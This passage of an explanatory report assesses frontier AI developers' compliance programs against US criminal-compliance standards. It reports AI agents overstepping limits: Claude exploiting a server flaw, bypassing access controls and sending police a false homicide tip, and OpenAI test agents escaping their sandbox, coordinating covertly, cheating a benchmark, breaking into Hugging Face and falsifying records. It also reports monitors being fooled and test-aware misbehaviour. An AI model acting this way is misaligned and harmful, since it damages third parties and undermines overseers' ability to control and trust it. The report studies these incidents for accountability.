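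California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to the government or to a superior. It would protect someone who reported that the finance director was inflating revenue, while SB 53 would not. The older law is more useful for reporting the crimes a developer's staff are most likely to commit.

### Federal protections and rewards

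Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. It would protect employees who report security flaws in AI systems or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

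Federal law protects only some reports. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, including to their own managers. The Dodd-Frank Act's stronger protections apply only to people who have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as AIWI points out. A manager who deliberately fires someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense also commits a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

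The Justice Department's Criminal Division also began a pilot program in August 2024 that pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers in certain corporate cases. In May 2025 the division added procurement fraud and sanctions violations to the program, both of which an AI developer's staff could commit. Appel (2026) reports in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that the new Fraud Division will create its own program. According to the Orange County Bar Association's *The Big Squeeze* (2026), whistleblowers can submit evidence anonymously, so a company may not know that an employee has gone to the government.

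A company has a reason to act quickly when someone reports a crime internally. Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that credit sometimes depends on a prompt and credible response to an internal report. Suppose an OpenAI employee reports that a safety claim to a federal agency was false, and the company treats the report as a disagreement between experts. If the review takes too long, the employee may go to the Justice Department first, and OpenAI could lose some of the leniency it would have earned by reporting itself.

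### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms, released former employees from most of the agreements and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

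A second complaint, made to the SEC in July 2024, was more relevant to criminal law. Whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements could have penalized staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and had required them to give up whistleblower rewards (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). SEC rules prohibit companies from impeding such reports.

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024, a month before the Vox story, and published its first whistleblowing policy that October. Under the January 2026 version, staff can report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. A prosecutor considering a recent crime would mostly care about the current rules. For a crime from early 2024, the old agreements could be very damaging, because prosecutors applying the ECCP consider how good the program was at the time of the offense.

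### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that competitive pressure was too strong for the companies' safety work, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

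Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more relevant to compliance. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, argued in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that its rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more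 capable.

Neither resignation alone shows that a company lacks the law-abiding culture the Guidelines require. In these accounts, neither Coxon nor Robinson accuses a company of committing a crime or punishing anyone for reporting one. A prosecutor could not fairly conclude from a resignation over extinction risk that managers tolerate fraud. People who resign in protest are also unrepresentative of the staff, although those who stay may have financial reasons to keep quiet.

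Robinson could still be a valuable witness. As the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, Robinson would probably know whether anyone had asked for a bad test result to sound better than it was, and who had approved the final text. Robinson's essay would also make it hard for OpenAI's directors to claim that nobody had warned them about launch pressure. If OpenAI later had several similar failures, a prosecutor could cite the warning, because under the Commission's commentary, repeated misconduct of the same kind counts against a program.

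Some evidence also favors the companies. Both critics spoke openly, and a senior Anthropic employee publicly agreed with one of them, which would be less likely if staff expected to be punished for candor. But this shows only that some well-known researchers feel safe speaking out, and a junior contractor might not.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, raises the question of retaliation more directly. The company says its investigation confirmed that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on 1 October that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organization. Forlini's *Controversy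 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

The fired OpenAI safety researchers denied the allegations in an open letter on 8 October and said the company's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

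The public evidence does not show who is right. A prosecutor would want to know exactly what the researchers shared, what concerns they had already raised inside the company, and who decided to fire them. It would be especially useful to know how OpenAI disciplined other employees who leaked information. If employees who leaked product plans to friends got only a warning, firing safety researchers for something similar would look like retaliation, whereas OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable if it had fired those employees too.

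SB 53 probably would not protect the alleged disclosure, because an outside safety organization is not on the law's list of recipients. But if the researchers had also raised covered concerns internally, and those reports contributed to the decision to fire them, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

Even a fair dismissal can scare other employees out of reporting concerns. OpenAI could reduce that risk by telling staff clearly which disclosures it prohibits and which the law protects. It could then check whether reports to the Integrity Line fall.

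### Discipline and pay

The Guidelines require a company to discipline people who fail to take reasonable steps against a crime, as well as those who commit it. This matters a lot at a large company, where a manager may ignore three warnings about a false document without ever handling it. Under the ECCP, prosecutors also ask whether a company punishes people consistently, and whether it can cancel or take back bonuses when it discovers misconduct.

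The nine elements that METR found to be common in frontier frameworks do not include discipline, pay or staff training. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises appropriate corrective action when it confirms a violation, and Anthropic made a similar promise in earlier versions of its policy. But "corrective action" could mean either disciplining the people responsible or only changing a procedure.

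No developer is publicly known to have punished anyone for breaking its framework. Anthropic allowed more time between rounds of tests after finishing one round late, but that does not show how it would treat a manager who knowingly released a model without a required test. Companies usually keep personnel matters private, so there may be cases that outsiders have not heard about, though a prosecutor could demand the records.

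OpenAI's October firings are the clearest public case of discipline, and they concerned information handling. The company's list of misconduct includes unauthorized disclosure and intentional violations of AI safety policy. To show that it disciplines people consistently, OpenAI would need evidence that it takes intentional safety violations as seriously as unauthorized disclosure.

No leading developer appears to have publicly tied pay to following its framework. Many employees own shares that could become more valuable after a successful launch, so they have a financial reason to ship. In 2024, after serious security breaches, Microsoft, which also has a framework, said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security. An AI developer could similarly hold back part of an executive's bonus until an outside reviewer had confirmed that every required test took place before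 release. A contract that put former employees' equity at risk for committing fraud would be much easier to defend than OpenAI's old exit agreements, which did so for criticizing the company.

### When a model breaks the rules

Discipline applies to people, and a company cannot deter AI models by docking one model's pay or firing it. It can retrain a model, restrict its access or withdraw it. These steps do not count as discipline, but they may prevent a repeat, so they help meet the Guidelines' separate requirement to respond to a crime once the company has found it.

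Suppose an AI agent sends a federal customer a summary that reports a failed safety test as a pass. After retraining the model and correcting the summary, the developer still has to find out who let the agent email customers without review, whether anyone had warned that person about similar errors, and who was supposed to check the messages. An engineer who followed a reasonable procedure but missed an unusual failure may need no punishment. Punishment is much more appropriate for a manager who had seen two earlier false summaries and then switched off the review to meet a deadline.

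A company could also easily blame the wrong person. The engineer who set the agent's permissions is simple to identify from the logs, while the executive who demanded the launch date may have left little record of it. Prosecutors would want to know whether the investigation went far enough up the company to find that executive.

Many software companies review failures without assigning blame, because engineers who fear punishment hide mistakes and the company then learns less. A developer could follow this practice consistently with the Guidelines by promising not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest error, while disciplining those who conceal problems or knowingly bypass a control. It would have to apply that promise to senior managers and junior staff alike.

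### Training staff on the framework

The Guidelines require practical training suited to people's roles, and publishing a framework on a website does not meet that requirement. Researchers need to know which test results they must escalate and to whom, and sales staff need to know which safety claims they can make and who has to check them.

Under the ECCP, prosecutors also ask how a company measures whether its training works. Attendance records are weak evidence because staff can attend a session and remember nothing. A developer could give staff a realistic case, such as a test that fails the evening before a launch, and see whether they use the right reporting channel. Florida subpoenaed OpenAI's internal training materials on threats and reports to the police, which suggests that prosecutors will look at what staff learned.

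Frontier developers also have to retrain employees often. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the first seven months of 2026, so an employee who studied it in January would have learned rules that the company replaced by the end of February.

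## Testing, monitoring and correction in practice

A company can have good rules, an active board and a busy hotline and still have a compliance program that does not work. Prosecutors therefore look at how the company tests its controls and what it does when one fails. Frontier developers publish many test results, but almost all are about models, and there is much less public evidence that anyone has tested the companies' own controls.

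### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model evaluation tests software. Testers give a model tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a program, and score the results. The scores help the developer decide what safeguards the model needs. Outside organizations sometimes run evaluations too. METR (2026), for instance, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

These tests can change what a company does. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A prosecutor would probably count that in OpenAI's favor, because a program that existed only on paper would not have delayed an important product.

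A compliance audit examines what people did. An auditor might pick ten recent model releases and check the records to see whether the required tests came before each release, the right person approved it, and the promised safeguards were running. If the company released two models before anyone approved them, it broke its own rules, even if both were harmless.

Testing models and auditing for crime cannot replace each other. A company can follow every rule and still release a dangerous model because its tests were weak. A model's score on a biology test does not show whether a salesperson told the truth about that score, and section 8B2.1 requires auditing that can detect crime.

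Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that the company had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' security-focused commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The disclosure raised Anthropic's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Model testing could easily miss such a failure, because a model can behave exactly as its evaluation predicted while a filter around it fails. Regular checks that each filter was working as intended would probably have found the gap sooner.

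### The missing audits

No leading developer is known to have released an independent audit of whether it followed its framework. In its 2024 and 2025 policies, Anthropic promised that a third party would review, about once a year, whether it had kept its main procedural commitments, but no such review appears to be public. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly independent audits of large developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

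Developers may have privately commissioned audits that they could show to prosecutors. The White House accord calls for outside auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, but it was only two months old when the department issued the December 2026 memo. As a listed company, Anthropic also needs an outside auditor for its financial statements, but that auditor has no general duty to check whether the company tested a model on time.

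METR has come close to auditing one control, the software Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents for severe misbehavior. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software by playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The test was part of a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR ran in February and March 2026 and published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

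METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, and a model would have to do much of its planning where monitors could read it. This is less reassuring about employees, because a dishonest engineer can plan in private, as the researcher did. A prosecutor might therefore ask what would stop an employee from switching off a monitor.

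### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026, METR also published at least four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. These fall between a model evaluation and an audit, because METR checks whether the evidence supports the company's argument that a risk is low.

| Published | What METR reviewed | What METR could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Anthropic sent METR a revised report before publication of the review |
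| 8 May | Automated research section of the February Risk Report | Additional private material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | METR called its own review relatively lightweight |
| 5 November | Automated research section of the August Risk Report | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Risk low, but models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

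The earliest of these, by METR (2026), suggests that Anthropic will revise a report while an outsider is examining it. In the May review, which was more critical, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and counted one missing answer as negative. The mistake was small, but it presumably made the company's case look slightly better. Someone checking the published figures against the survey responses should have caught it, and the same kind of check would help prevent false statements to investors or a federal agency.

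The November review concerned a more important statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than the factor of two in its threshold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

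In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

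Anthropic can fairly say that its public statement matched its best estimate. But the estimate was very uncertain, and the public version placed it on the reassuring side of the threshold without mentioning the uncertainty. An independent reviewer who compared the two versions before publication could have asked Anthropic to add a sentence disclosing it.

METR's later estimate shows how large the uncertainty was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate by October, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR made this estimate after eleven weeks at the company, where it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and conducted about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of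 its models.

The public cannot check most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now the Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had even more control over the October review of its Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

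Redactions would matter less in a criminal case, because prosecutors can subpoena the full documents. The company's veto over publication is a more serious weakness, because a reviewer who needs permission to publish may soften a criticism, though there is no sign that METR did.

Even with the redactions, outsiders could draw conclusions from METR's assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. Four days later, the company announced that it had. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and was giving a personal opinion.

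METR assessed risk in these reviews, so they do not show whether Anthropic's staff followed the company's procedures. A prosecutor would still need to find out, for instance, whether the board received its quarterly updates on violations or whether anyone released a model without the required approval.

### Risk reports and ratings

Anthropic's Risk Reports are unusually detailed for a company's description of its own dangers. The August edition has 186 pages and includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, praised the company for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. The praise assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst, and an auditor's job would be to test that assumption.

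In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that even a company that adopted the best practices from all the frameworks would score only 52%.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, used a broader method for its Winter 2025 index. A panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

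A prosecutor should not give these grades much weight. SaferAI mostly measured what companies had written, and a company could improve its score by writing a better document that nobody followed. The institute also considered some of the companies' conduct, but its experts could not inspect internal records. The ratings could be more useful as a source of questions. If SaferAI told a developer in 2025 that it had no numerical limit on acceptable risk, a prosecutor could ask who read that criticism and what they decided to do about it.

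### Missed and disputed commitments

Some developers have missed commitments whose timing anyone could check. xAI said in February 2025 that it would publish a revised framework within three months, but did not publish it until August. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a safety document for it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitments, but the company maintained that it was honoring them.

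A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is harder to judge. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework required at that level, and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not.

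OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant. An auditor would look for a record of that interpretation from before the release. OpenAI's explanation would be convincing if staff had written it down months earlier, but much less so if they had first thought of it when the missing safeguards threatened to delay the launch.

None of these cases suggests a federal crime by itself. But a company that regularly missed its own deadlines without consequences would find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that its staff took other rules seriously. Anthropic handled its late round of tests better, since it disclosed and explained the delay.

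### Claude's actions on real websites

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them.

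Philadelphia police marked Claude's false homicide tip as spam. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it. The police said unsolved murder "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

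Anthropic published a wider account on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
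- using link-shortening services to get around the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

Nobody appears to have wanted Claude to do any of this, so a prosecution over these incidents is unlikely. The incidents are still a useful test of Anthropic's controls, because an employee who knowingly ran commands on someone else's server without permission could be guilty of a crime.

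Detection was the weakest part of Anthropic's response. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, Anthropic notified police within about 19 days of the discovery, and most of the delay came from its failure to notice the tip sooner.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, had missed a break-in from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. On 9 September it reported no further cases as severe as the break-ins.

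By then the false tip was more than seven weeks old. Its transcript may not have been among the 481 million, or the search may have missed it because it was not a break-in. The search shows that Anthropic was willing to spend a lot on detection, but prosecutors would want routine monitoring that could detect a false report to the police within days.

Anthropic's four categories classify what Claude did, but prosecutors looking for a root-cause analysis under the ECCP would also look for the human decisions behind it. Someone designed a task that let a model fill in forms on random live websites, where the recipient might be a detective or an emergency service. Anthropic should be able to say who approved that design, whether they considered excluding such sites, and who was supposed to read the logs. It reasonably withheld the organizations' names and some details to protect them, so outsiders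 cannot fully judge its analysis.

Anthropic did much better at correction. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), which directly prevents another evaluation from sending a false tip. The change could also make the tests less realistic, because Anthropic sells models that use the web and would have to test them on copies of websites.

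Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another new control, a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might have detected nothing unusual in the Philadelphia case, because Claude was supposed to be using live web pages.

The suspension also covers only evaluations, while the October report includes incidents from internal use. Staff presumably still need agents with internet access for ordinary work. Anthropic would need a different control for those agents, such as requiring a person to approve any form addressed to a government agency. If similar incidents continued, its managers could no longer say they had not foreseen them.

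### What evaluations can miss

Even a developer that tests carefully can miss a dangerous ability. An evaluation shows what a model did with particular instructions and tools, and someone may later get it to do much more with better ones. Testing can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

Rare misbehavior is also easy to miss in testing. If a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing it. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the harmful thing about ten times a day.

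Tests can also become too easy. According to the ai.rud.is commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Such a test cannot show whether a model is slightly or far above the level of ability that worries the developer.

The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic concedes this risk in its August Risk Report. It also accepts that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

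A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test resembles Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they ended, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 because its employees had built the software to cheat. A model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so the behavior alone would not make its developer guilty. But an executive who knew that a model behaved worse outside tests, and still told a federal agency that the test results were reliable, could be guilty of making a false statement.

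### Whether the best available tests are good enough

Regulators would probably accept imperfect model tests under certain conditions. The Sentencing Guidelines require reasonable steps, which can't include a test that nobody knows how to build. The EU Code of Practice asks for at least "state of the art" model evaluations, which also ties the standard to what is currently possible.

The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs even though clinical trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect. In return, it requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their drugs after approval and to report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them. An AI developer could similarly argue that its tests were adequate despite their gaps if it monitored its models well after release and reported problems quickly. Anthropic's handling of the false police tip would not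 have supported that argument.

"Best available" also has to mean more than what other AI companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 civil case, tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few companies supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case does not bind prosecutors, but they could easily apply its reasoning to a developer that declined a cheap and effective test because its rivals did not use it.

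Model testing is still immature, but that does not excuse the lack of compliance audits. Auditors in other industries have long known how to check whether an approval came before a product launch or whether a sales claim matches the test record. A developer could hire a firm to make these checks now, giving it access to the records while barring it from publishing trade secrets.

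## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion judged by the criteria

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. No charges are publicly known, and the evidence so far probably would not support a hacking conviction. The incident is still a good case for trying out the prosecutors' test because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published detailed accounts of it.

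### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure its models' full capabilities, it made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses for customers. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some got online and looked for ways to cheat on the benchmark, which led them to Hugging Face.

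Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had run the whole attack, but the company did not yet know whose model they used. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models were its own. Its postmortem of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traced most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part.

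Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report that OpenAI published with its postmortem.

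The order of events matters for both the criminal question and the compliance one:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious internal activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
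| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has already reported to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Other developers soon reported incidents too. In July, Anthropic disclosed the first of four break-ins by Claude models, and Meta's disclosure came later. OpenAI kept finding more cases, and by 30 September it had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

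### Whether anyone committed a crime

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, the offense that fits best is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The agents clearly got into computers they had no permission to use, and they took information. A prosecutor would have a straightforward case against a human employee who did the same things on purpose.

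The difficulty is the word "intentionally". Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in this offense in 1986, and a Senate committee said it wanted to punish deliberate entry, not mistaken, inadvertent or careless entry. Another part of the act covers people who recklessly cause damage, but they must still have entered the computer intentionally. So even if OpenAI ran the test recklessly, that would not be enough to convict it under either provision.

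Most lawyers would therefore doubt that OpenAI committed this crime. Its staff asked the models to attack software prepared for a benchmark, and nobody is known to have wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized, but this doesn't establish intent on OpenAI's part, because respondeat superior covers only the intent of people.

In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He had not expected it to do so much damage, but the Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, and he had written the program to enter other people's computers. An OpenAI employee who had directed the agents at Hugging Face likewise could not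 escape liability by saying the experiment got out of hand. An employee who expected the agents to stay inside the test is in a different position, because that employee did not intend the access.

A prosecutor bringing the case would focus on the warnings. OpenAI set powerful models to work on hacking, learned that some were ignoring their limits, and resumed testing four days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Criminal law sometimes treats a person as intending a result they knew was practically certain, even if they did not want it. On this view, if someone at OpenAI let the test continue knowing that more break-ins would follow, they intended those break-ins.

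The known facts do not meet that standard. The warnings of 27 June and 5 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and before testing resumed, responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Expecting agents to misuse an internal server is also different from being practically certain that they will attack another company. However, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that in May, agents in unrelated training runs had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. The prosecutor's argument would be much stronger if an employee noticed this at the time, understood it and allowed similar runs to continue, but it is unknown whether anyone did.

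Willful blindness would not help much either. The responders on 27 June investigated the alert and reached what now looks like the wrong conclusion, which is poor judgment but not a refusal to look. Even if they had refused, willful blindness can substitute for knowledge but probably not for intent.

A prosecutor would also have difficulty combining what different people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury combine several employees' knowledge to find that a bank had knowingly broken its reporting duties. At OpenAI, one team knew about the message board in May, and other staff knew about the compromised service in July. Combining their knowledge might show that the company "knew" its agents were cooperating to get around controls, but it would not show that anybody intended a break-in. Later courts have also been reluctant to establish a guilty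 mind this way.

State law could be somewhat easier to use than the federal act. California's computer crime statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. That wording better fits a person who sets an agent running, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the person knew about the unauthorized access.

### The investigations so far

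The public investigations have come mostly from state attorneys general and concern OpenAI's safeguards and statements more than hacking charges. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announces a letter in which 15 states accuse the company of a complete lack of oversight.

Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August under its law against deceptive trade practices. The 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover everyone involved in the test, the safety measures OpenAI used, its policies for testing models safely, and any similar intrusions. OpenAI must also identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and hand over the related documents.

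That last request could reveal whether managers ignored a specific warning, which would matter a great deal in a criminal case. It could also discourage employees from speaking up in the future if they think their names will end up in a government file. OpenAI could ask Alabama to keep the names confidential.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October. Bonta argued that developers are morally and legally responsible for making sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing, and that those who fail "can and should be held legally accountable" (quoted in Duball). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models.

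*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had since also served an investigative subpoena. Delaware has particular leverage because of the terms on which its attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring. One of those terms gives the safety committee the power to halt a release, but this would have been of limited use here because OpenAI never intended to release the model that caused most of the trouble.

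Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers. No federal criminal case had become public by early December, although Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could have led to an unannounced investigation.

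### Assuming an offense

This section assumes, hypothetically and contrary to anything now known, that a manager at OpenAI knew the agents were breaking into outside systems and deliberately kept the test running for the company's benefit. The other facts are as OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators have described them. OpenAI could then be guilty of computer intrusion, and prosecutors would have to decide how much credit its compliance program deserved.

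In the table, "established" means the victim's or investigators' evidence supports the answer, or OpenAI has admitted or documented it. "Disputed" means the known facts support more than one reasonable answer, and "unknown" means there is no public evidence either way.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI foresee the risk? | Yes in general, but it underestimated its models | Established |
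| Did its framework cover the test? | Its main rules concern released models and those at "Critical" | Disputed |
| Who approved the test and its restart? | No name or office is public | Unknown |
| Who detected the intrusion first? | Hugging Face | Established |
| Was OpenAI's disclosure voluntary? | It came forward quickly, but the victim already had its own evidence | Disputed |
| Can outsiders reconstruct the attack? | Mostly, although agents falsified some records | Established for 7–13 July |
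| What did OpenAI correct? | Testing, monitoring and escalation | Changes established, effectiveness unknown |
| Did anyone face discipline over the test? | No case is public | Unknown |

### Foreseeing the risk

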